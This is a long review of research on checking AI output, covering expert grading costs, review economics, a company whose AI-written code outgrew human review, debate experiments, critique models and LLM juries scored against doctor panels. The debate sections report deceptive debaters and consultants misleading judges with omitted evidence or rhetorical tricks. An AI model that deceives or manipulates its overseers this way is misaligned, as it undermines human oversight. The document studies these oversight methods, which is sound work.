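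Experts in the same occupation were given the request and any reference files, and ranked unlabelled results from models and a human professional. Some experts may have recognised the models by their style. Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a result the first time they graded a task, which cost $86 at median wages. Doing the task by hand took 404 minutes and cost $361. If every comparison cost $86, grading one model would cost about $170,000, though experts presumably worked faster when they graded a task again.

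Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives full credit for the same verdict and half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Picking winners by coin toss would score 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less directly applicable to ordered verdicts like these, although alpha can handle them.

Some of the disagreement may come from individual raters changing their minds. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of users changed a rating when they repeated it after a short interval.

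OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader's margin above chance was only about three-quarters of the experts'. It agreed less with experts about results from OpenAI's own more capable models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own output more highly. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts as the main method and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

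### When using a model saves money

A cheap model can still be an expensive way to work if somebody has to review everything it produces. Suppose a firm pays M for a model's attempt and R for an expert to review it. If the output isn't usable, someone does the job by hand for H. With a share w of usable outputs, the average cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H

Doing everything by hand costs H, so using the model pays when

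M + R < wH

Suppose a job costs $400 to do by hand, the model's output costs $100 to review, and running the model costs almost nothing. The firm saves money only if more than 25% of the outputs are usable. At exactly 25%, it spends $100 per job on review and an average of $300 on redoing failures, which adds up to the $400 it would have spent without the model.

Patwardhan and colleagues apply this model to their own data, counting an output as usable only if an expert preferred it to the professional's. The table shows how many times cheaper or faster the work was with AI than by hand. A value below 1 means the work was more expensive or slower with AI.

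| Model | Outputs preferred | Cost saving without review | Cost saving with review | Time saving with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.12× |

Review and rework reduce GPT-5's cost advantage from 474 times to 1.18 times. The model's attempt cost only about 76 cents, so making it free would hardly change the second figure. These figures are for 2025 models. Newer models probably produce more usable work, but better work can take just as long to read.

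The calculation underestimates the models in one respect, because work can be usable without being better than a professional's. When other experts looked at GPT-5 outputs that had lost, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If that rate holds for all of the 61% of outputs that experts didn't prefer, only about 18% of GPT-5's work was unusable. The average cost per task would then be about $150, compared with $307 on the stricter definition and $361 by hand.

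The calculation is too generous in another respect, because it assumes that the reviewer never accepts a harmful output. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the losing outputs were catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

A further term can cover missed errors. Let w now be the share of outputs that the reviewer accepts, rightly or wrongly. Let m be the share of all outputs with a serious error that the reviewer misses, and L the average loss from each one. Using the model pays when

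M + R + mL < wH

In the $400 example, suppose the reviewer accepts 60% of the outputs, so the firm appears to save $140 per job. If 6% of outputs contain a serious error and the reviewer catches two-thirds of these, m is 2%, and the saving disappears once the average missed error costs $7,000. If the reviewer misses two-thirds, as the physicians did with flawed replies to patients, m rises to 4% and the saving disappears at $3,500. People doing the work by hand also make serious errors, so m should include only the errors beyond those they would have made.

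The same arithmetic applies to adding a second reviewer. Panels multiply R, and even in the experiments with machine-written paragraphs, groups of freelancers cost up to $32 per short article. Suppose a second reviewer costs another $100 and catches half of the errors the first one missed, reducing m from 2% to 1%. Including the extra rework and ignoring false alarms, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than $10,400. With 60% of outputs accepted, doing the work by hand would already be cheaper at that point. If the first reviewer accepted 90%, two reviewers would be the cheapest arrangement when a missed error costs between $10,400 and $15,600.

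### Ways to read less

The simplest way to save reviewing time is to read a random sample. Suppose people check 100 of 10,000 answers and find errors in ten. The true share of answers with errors is probably between about 5% and 18%. At $4 per answer, checking the sample costs $400, compared with $40,000 for checking every answer. But nearly all the errors remain in the 9,900 unread answers. Even if the sample had contained no errors, as many as 3% of all the answers could contain them.

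Triage sends only doubtful items to people, so that they spend their time where errors are most likely. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and that later claims in a biography were wrong more often than earlier ones. A reviewer with limited time could therefore start with obscure subjects and the ends of long answers.

Triage misses errors that look safe. If a model does the sorting and tends to pass unsupported claims, as ChatGPT did, reviewers never see the ones it passes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a model flags 150 claims, including 70 of the false ones. Reviewers would read 85% fewer claims, but even if they made no mistakes, they would catch only 70% of the errors. The organisers wouldn't know about the other 30 unless someone checked a random sample of the unflagged claims.

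A third approach makes each item faster to check. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, which links phrases in a generated text to the data behind them. To summarize a basketball game, the model writes text with placeholders such as "visiting team's city", and software fills them in from the table of statistics. Readers can hover over a number to see which entry it came from.

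In one study, 60 people judged whether summaries contained an error. Each person saw two summaries with links and two without. Each incorrect summary had one link replaced with a link to another value that differed by no more than two. People took about 20% less time with the links and found the task easier, but they were no more likely to find the errors.

They also felt 5% more confident but were no more accurate. In the $400 example, a 20% saving on review would reduce the required share of usable outputs from 25% to 20%, but the links wouldn't reduce the cost of missed errors. The words around a linked number can still be wrong, such as when a summary gives the right score but calls a narrow win a rout. SymGen also needs structured data that the organisers trust, which a clinic or newsroom often doesn't have.

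An ordinary citation helps readers much less. In Min and colleagues' study, 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not help readers tell which sentences were supported.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines model scores for many texts with human scores for a few. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to the evaluation of AI systems. In its simplest form:

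estimate = model's average score for all texts + average of (human score − model score) for the texts people checked

Suppose a model grades 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People check a random 200 of the 10,000 and pass 74%, while the model passed 81% of the same 200. The model was seven points too lenient on the sample, so subtracting seven points from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of about 73%. This corrects only the average and doesn't show which of the other 9,800 answers the model misjudged.

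The method saves much human work only if the model usually agrees with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two chatbot answers was better in 39,716 comparisons, and matched the human choice 68.34% of the time. If each side wins about half the comparisons, combining 1,000 human judgements with the model's using the simple formula would be only as informative as about 790 human judgements alone, because the model's mistakes add more noise than its correct answers remove. An improved method, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the model's scores, which would make the 1,000 judgements worth at most about 1,160. A model, or a jury of models, that matched people 95% of the time would make them worth about 5,000.

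Most versions also require the organisers to choose the sample for human checking without looking at earlier results. A team that uses triage therefore can't reuse its doubtful items for the correction unless its version of the method accounts for how it chose them. Otherwise, it needs a separate random sample.

### A company where output grew faster than review

The cost model assumes that a firm can always buy more reviewing time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the review of code, rather than prose, at a company where reviewing time ran short. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of this mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

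The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The company reached its goal after ten months, but by then the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of requests without human review grew roughly ninefold.

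The share of requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. This suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and spent little of it on the extra requests, although a reviewer can read a request carefully and approve it without comment.

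He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-authored changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. These coarse measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain, and the data come from one company with generous AI budgets. Software teams can also run automated tests on a change, while teams writing reports or replies to patients have fewer such safeguards if their reviewers stop reading closely.

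The company measured success by merged pull requests, which did not reflect the decline in human review. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read.

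## People judging arguments between AI systems

Splitting an answer into single claims doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell whether the claims are true. To help such a reviewer, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A human judge, who could not have settled the question alone, decides which system wins. Unlike the members of a deliberating panel, the two systems compete to persuade someone who takes no part in the argument.

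### The rules of a debate

In the simplest version:

1. Both systems see the question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
4. One system wins and the other loses.

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so it is ahead until the first system points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess one narrow point instead of comparing everything about the two places.

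The debates are mainly meant for training. The judge's verdicts reward the winning system, and a trained system can then answer questions without a debate. A judge who often believed falsehoods would therefore train the systems to produce them. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

A counting problem shows why this might be so. Suppose a system claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are really 172. It must then say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of these figures has to be false. Its opponent picks a false one, and the first system has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

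In complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge could handle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy because they don't expect practical training methods to solve every problem in PSPACE.

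The opponent in the counting example has to know which half contains the false figure, and finding out may take a lot of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme assumes the honest side can carry out exponentially many steps. They describe rules under which the honest side can win with far fewer steps.

The judge must be able to assess the last point correctly and must not stop listening too early. Someone who stopped after the remark about the passport would have wrongly ruled out Bali. The judge also needs genuine evidence. Two systems can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

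### Testing debate with a hidden text

To find out whether debate helps, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. The usual solution is to let the debaters read a text and hide it from the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with science-fiction stories:

1. The judge sees a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them correct.
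2. Each debater argues for one answer in up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation.
3. Software highlights passages that match the story word for word, so the judge knows they are genuine.
4. The judge can comment or ask questions, and states how likely each answer is.
5. The judge either pays a small penalty for another round or stops, which makes the current probabilities final.

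The baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer and the judge questions them. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. This is harsher than asking a real chatbot, which may be right much more than half the time.

The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by leaving out the passages that would have exposed them. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because six participants belonged to the research team and the consultancies began months after the debates.

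When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges as a consultant. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the correct one.

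Michael and colleagues scored each judge on the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round to account for time. Answering "50–50" immediately would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages for the other three arrangements were between −1.16 and −1.24. By this measure, judges in those three arrangements would have done better to answer "50–50" immediately, because confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered their scores by more than their correct answers raised them.

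Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear gain with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts well. In 953 judgements on 47 questions, the judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. In a separate test on other questions, people who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time.

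In earlier research, people who could read the full stories scored 89%, so the debate judges did nearly as well from a few quotations. Asking the debaters questions did not make the judges more accurate. The judges spent more than 1,000 hours on the work, or a little over nine minutes per judgement if that total covers all 6,476 judgements in the project, including pilots.

Most of the remaining errors came from the debaters. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. This helps explain why GPT-4 failed in Michael and colleagues' experiment, since an honest debater that misses the decisive passage gives the judge little evidence for the correct answer.

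Khan and colleagues also combined the verdicts of up to six judges, giving more weight to confident ones. This raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Five independent judges who were each 88% accurate would reach 98.6% by majority vote, so these judges seem to have shared few errors. The researchers don't know how much of the gain came from averaging out weak debates and how much from averaging out careless judges. If an organisation showed the same debate to six people, a missing quotation would mislead them all.

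### Short debates that did not help

Two earlier experiments with the same kind of question found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote one argument for each answer, but the arguments did not help readers who hadn't seen the whole text. The same group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

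One explanation is that the exchanges were too short to expose a lie. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who had stopped after one round. But when Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, language model judges were most accurate after one or two. The quality of the evidence may matter more than the length of the debate. In another test by Khan and colleagues, model judges were less accurate when debaters couldn't quote, and most accurate when debaters could only quote, without adding arguments of their own.

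### Claims on which judges already have an opinion

Many people already have opinions on the subjects they ask chatbots about, whereas few have opinions about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Experts had provided the reference answers after checking the claims against journal articles. GPT-4o either argued both sides or argued one side as a consultant, and it could cite reference sources.

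The participants completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each, or about 164 hours in total. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Of the judges who started with the correct answer and met a consultant arguing against it, about half changed their minds.

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. In the consultancies, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views and rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues say that debate helped people with mainstream views most, because it left them 15 points more accurate than consultancy did, compared with a statistically insignificant five points for sceptics, but that difference arose in the consultancies.

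The experiment compared debate only with consultancy. Judges might have done just as well by spending the 11 minutes reading the sources that GPT-4o cited. They could have done this for many of these claims, but it wouldn't work for a question whose sources only an expert could follow.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested newer debaters on less familiar subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text to quote. About half the judges started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Across the five experiments, 507 people each judged only one debate or consultancy.

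Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but stayed roughly the same after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The rise looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that this group had 92 members, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68% for their final accuracy, so they may have ended up no better than chance.

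| Debaters and subject | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | 49% |

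Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten points in four of the five comparisons, but judges were much more accurate when the debaters had a hidden text to quote. Their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, even the most confident 28% of verdicts were right only 75% of the time. An organisation that sent only the doubtful cases to an expert would miss many more errors with judges like Carro and colleagues'.

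Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the debate for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Because the judges had already given a verdict on the same debate, this comparison helps isolate the effect of discussion, which the experiments with machine-written paragraphs left unclear. The debaters had probably already made the main arguments, so the judges had little to tell one another.

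Combining judges' votes improved accuracy slightly, from 61.3% for individual judges to 62.5% with a majority vote and 65.3% with a vote weighted by confidence. The paper reports gains of nearly 20 points for voting, but these compare the groups' verdicts before and after the debate, so most of the gain came from the debate.

When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

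### Persuasion and truth

The main objection to debate is that a judge may reward persuasion instead of truth. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts could choose their subject, prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses.

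The usual reply is that a debate includes a second, equally persuasive system with a strong incentive to expose the first. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders had no such opponent, so their conversations were closer to consultancy. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The debates described above limit both sides to the same number of words, which stops either from winning by writing more.

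Some evidence suggests that persuasive skill helps the honest side more. In a tournament Khan and colleagues ran with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the most persuasive debaters gained the most from arguing for the correct answer, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. But companies train these models to be honest, and the debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A system trained to deceive might not be at such a disadvantage.

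In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the objection inside a debate. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and the judge had not read the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, by moving a favourable point to where it might shape the judge's first impression, adding logical fallacies, using technical jargon, or making the argument longer.

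The researchers paid people recruited online $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict, and analysed verdicts from 369 of them. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If an honest and a dishonest debater would otherwise each win half the time, these techniques would let the dishonest one win about 59% of the time. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate.

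The experiment shows that judges respond to rhetoric, but it doesn't fully test whether an opponent could counter it. The researchers rewrote one side's statements and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was answering arguments the judge never saw. An opponent who had seen the rewritten arguments could have pointed out the fallacy or explained the jargon. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved none the other way, which probably made the effect larger than typical rhetoric would produce.

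Only 30% of the judges who saw a rewritten debate correctly identified which side was using the tricks. Of those who did, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. An opponent that pointed out the tricks might therefore have reduced their effect. Repeating the experiment with a new reply from the other side would show by how much.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the honest side spoke first in the same two mysteries every time, and those may have been easier. Either way, accuracy averaged over the two orders was only about 52%, so these debates did little to help people find the culprit.

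Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges. Those who cited evidence may have been better judges to begin with, but the result fits Khan and colleagues' finding that verified quotations help the honest side. Asking judges which piece of evidence decided their verdict would be an easy precaution.

### Written critiques

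In a simpler arrangement, one model answers a question and another lists the answer's faults. The reviewer reads both. This takes less reading than a debate, but the first model doesn't reply to the criticisms, so the reviewer has to recognise any mistaken ones unaided.

OpenAI's CriticGPT writes critiques of computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared critiques of the altered code. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including how thorough it was and whether it contained imaginary bugs or trivial complaints. Longer critiques tended to cover more problems but also raised more false ones.

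This is a trade-off between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and the right balance depends on the reader. The paper compares a critique that correctly describes one serious bug but also makes a false claim with a critique that raises only two minor quibbles. An experienced programmer would gain more from the first because they could dismiss the false claim, but someone who believed the claim might break working code by acting on it.

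Critiques are also less useful when the model is already better at the task than the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a review of earlier research which found that people struggle to add anything in such cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who checked long GPT-4 answers by searching online, some with research guidance from GPT-4. It concludes that it is hard to help people who have already seen an answer from a system that is usually right.

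The largest recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem. Its 416 participants made 35,613 judgements on tasks in six fields. They corrected the AI's errors less often when given the kinds of AI help tested, even when their overall accuracy rose. This resembles the automation bias of physicians who follow a model's wrong diagnosis.

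An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 answers correctly. A person working alone gets 60 of those 80 right, plus 10 of the 20 that the model gets wrong. With the model's help, the person gets 76 of the 80 right but only 4 of the 20. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, which is no better than the model alone, and they catch 4 of the model's errors instead of 10.

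Shi and colleagues also tried combining separate judgements from people and AI systems. On average, this was little better than using the more accurate of the two. But people and AI systems made different mistakes, so a better way to combine their judgements could still help.

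## Juries of language models measured against panels of doctors

Model juries, like the one that screened papers for the Agents4Science conference, owe much to Verga and colleagues (2024). Their Panel of LLM Evaluators averaged the scores of several small models from different families. According to Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky's *RoPoLL* (2026), the panel matched or beat a single large model in the 2024 experiments. Norris and Yanishevsky (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*, say it also cost less.

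Those results are for models from 2024. A study from April 2026 used a jury of three leading models instead of small ones. This gives up much of the saving but is a stronger test of whether a jury can stand in for experts.

### Three hundred hospital cases

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, compared a jury with panels of doctors on 300 cases from South African public hospitals:

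1. Two specialists, either internal medicine physicians or paediatricians, studied each case separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis and write down their reasoning.
2. The same panel scored one model's diagnosis of the case against its own. The panels also scored 30 diagnoses by the doctors on the ward, for a total of 330.
3. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 separately scored 3,334 diagnoses, of which models had written 3,034 and ward doctors 300. The jury's score was the average of the three.
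4. A second set of expert panels re-scored 30 of the models' diagnoses.

Each diagnosis received up to four scores from 1 to 5. Three rated the diagnosis itself, the differential diagnosis (the list of possible conditions drawn up when the patient arrives, before any test results), and the clinical reasoning, which the ward doctors had not recorded. The fourth rated the risk to the patient if doctors treated them according to the diagnosis. The researchers subtracted this risk score from 6 to get a safety score, so that higher is better on all four.

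The jury and the re-scoring panels both received the first panels' diagnoses as an answer key, and both were judged against the first panels' scores. The jury therefore only had to compare one written diagnosis with another, not diagnose a patient. If the first panel got a case wrong, a jury that marked down the right diagnosis would appear to be correct.

This arrangement saves scoring time, but doctors still have to write the key. A jury can then reuse it for any number of models. Here each key was used for about 11 diagnoses.

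### The same order, lower marks

The jury ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the first panels but scored them about one point lower on average, and it rarely gave a 5. In the table, rank correlation (Spearman's rho) measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the diagnoses, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance on the scores themselves and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones.

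| Compared with the first panels | Diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points by which the jury scored lower | 0.89 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Rank correlation, jury | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rank correlation, re-scoring panels | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, jury | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, jury after calibration | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
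| Weighted kappa, re-scoring panels | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

On all four scores, the jury's ranking was closer to the first panels' ranking than the re-scoring panels' ranking was. But the re-scoring panels saw only 30 diagnoses, so their figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for their rank correlation on the diagnosis score runs from 0.07 to 0.67.

Rouillard and colleagues also compared the jury with the second set of doctors on random samples drawn repeatedly from the same 30 diagnoses. The jury had the higher rank correlation in 99.7% of the samples for reasoning, but in only 76% for the diagnosis score. The evidence that the jury beat these doctors is strong for reasoning but weak for the diagnosis.

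For someone choosing between diagnostic models, the ranking of the models matters more than the score of any one diagnosis. Rouillard and colleagues ranked eight models by a weighted average of their diagnosis, differential diagnosis and safety scores. The jury's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the panels' ranking, so the jury and the panels put about 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order. The jury's three models did not noticeably favour diagnoses from their own companies' models, and the largest average difference was 0.04 points.

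### Dangerous diagnoses

A jury could rank diagnoses well on average and still rate a few harmful ones as safe. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error whenever the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the re-scoring panels on 16.7%. The researchers estimated a probability of about 96% that the jury's true error rate is lower than the panels' rate.

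The re-scoring panels' figure reflects at most two errors, because the panels saw only two of the nine diagnoses on which anyone made a severe error. The jury's figure reflects four errors among about 95 dangerous diagnoses.

The jury's low scores also made severe errors unlikely. When the first panel gave a safety score of 2, the jury could make a severe error only if all three models gave a 5. The severe error rate therefore needs to be read alongside the jury's false alarm rate.

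The jury of three models did slightly worse than o3 alone, which had a rate of 3.2%, because the models' errors were correlated. At least one model made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and a majority made the same error on five of those.

Some of the disagreements had causes other than errors by the jury. In one case, the first panel overlooked the mention of tuberculosis in a diagnosis and marked the diagnosis as dangerous for leaving it out. In another, the panel thought that a stroke in a young patient needed different treatment, but the jury's input did not include the patient's age.

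### Fitting the jury's scores to the panel's

A judge who is always a point too harsh is easy to correct. Rouillard and colleagues corrected the jury's scores by calibration, which means learning from examples how to convert them into the panel's scores. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting conversion that never reverses the order of two scores. For example, if the panel gave an average of 3.8 to the diagnoses that o3 scored 3, a 3 from o3 would become 3.8.

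They fitted a separate conversion for each model and each kind of score, 12 in all. To test the conversions, they repeatedly fitted them on four-fifths of the 330 diagnoses and applied them to the rest. The average gap between jury and panel disappeared, and weighted kappa rose on all four scores, though the gain on safety was not statistically significant. The rank correlations barely changed, as expected from a method that preserves order.

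Calibration also reduced the jury's typical error on safety (root mean squared error) from 1.7 points to 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the re-scoring panels. Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the calibrated jury matched or outperformed these doctors, but only the jury had been fitted to the first panels' scores.

This measure also favors scores close to the average. Judging by the calibrated jury's error and rank correlation, a reviewer who gave every diagnosis the panels' average safety score would have had a typical error of about 1.5, and so would have "outperformed" the doctors without reading anything. The rank correlations are better evidence for the jury because a constant score can't rank diagnoses.

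The results may not carry over to other settings. Rouillard and colleagues cite a study of clinical support in Rwanda in which the best model judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. The judges did much worse in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed.

### When one judge breaks

Calibration corrects a steady bias, but model judges can also fail suddenly. Acharya and colleagues describe judges that refuse to answer, give everything top marks or return text that the scoring software can't read. The software may then record a score of zero. Across 13 judges, an average of 0.6% of answers were unreadable on one set of texts and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge failed on 33% of some multilingual texts.

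Suppose three judges score two diagnoses out of 5, and the software can't read judge C's answer about the first.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis, all judges working | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 4 |
| First diagnosis, C recorded as 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3.00 | 4 |
| First diagnosis, C recorded as 500 | 4 | 5 | 500 | 169.67 | 5 |
| Second diagnosis, all judges working | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 3 |

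With C recorded as 0, the mean ranks the better diagnosis below the worse one, but the median (the middle of the three scores) still ranks them correctly.

If judge C gave every diagnosis a 0, the mean would be too low, but calibration could correct it, and the ranking of the diagnoses would depend only on A and B. The median would always equal the lower of A's and B's scores. The median is most useful when a judge fails on some texts but not others.

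Acharya and colleagues give a formula for the damage to the mean. If one of N judges fails on a share α of texts, and its average score when it fails is b instead of the correct t, the mean shifts on average by

α(b − t) / N

If one judge on a panel of three records a zero 30% of the time when the correct score is 4, the panel's mean falls by 0.4 points on average. Because the judge's error can be any size, the shift has no upper limit. Adding judges doesn't remove the problem, since a large enough error can still shift the mean of a larger panel by the same amount.

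Their replacement, RoPoLL, uses the geometric median. Each judge scores several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so its scores can be plotted as a point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. For a single quality, it is the ordinary median. With several qualities, it can also discount a judge whose separate scores look plausible but whose combination of scores is far from everyone else's. Its error stays bounded as long as fewer than half the judges are broken.

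On a scale of 0 to 5, one broken judge in three can move the mean by at most 1.67 points. The shift is unlimited only if the software accepts scores outside that range. Organisers can reject a score of 500 and treat an unreadable answer as missing, then ask the model again. These checks don't catch a judge that gives everything top marks, so a median is still useful.

Acharya and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the judges' scores. When the false scores were random extremes within the scale, RoPoLL's error was about 19% lower than the mean's. It was lower by orders of magnitude only when false scores could fall far outside the scale. In their abstract on the conference website, they claim gains of one to three orders of magnitude for both kinds of corruption, which doesn't fit the 19% in the full paper. When judges make only small errors centred on the correct score, the mean is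 more accurate.

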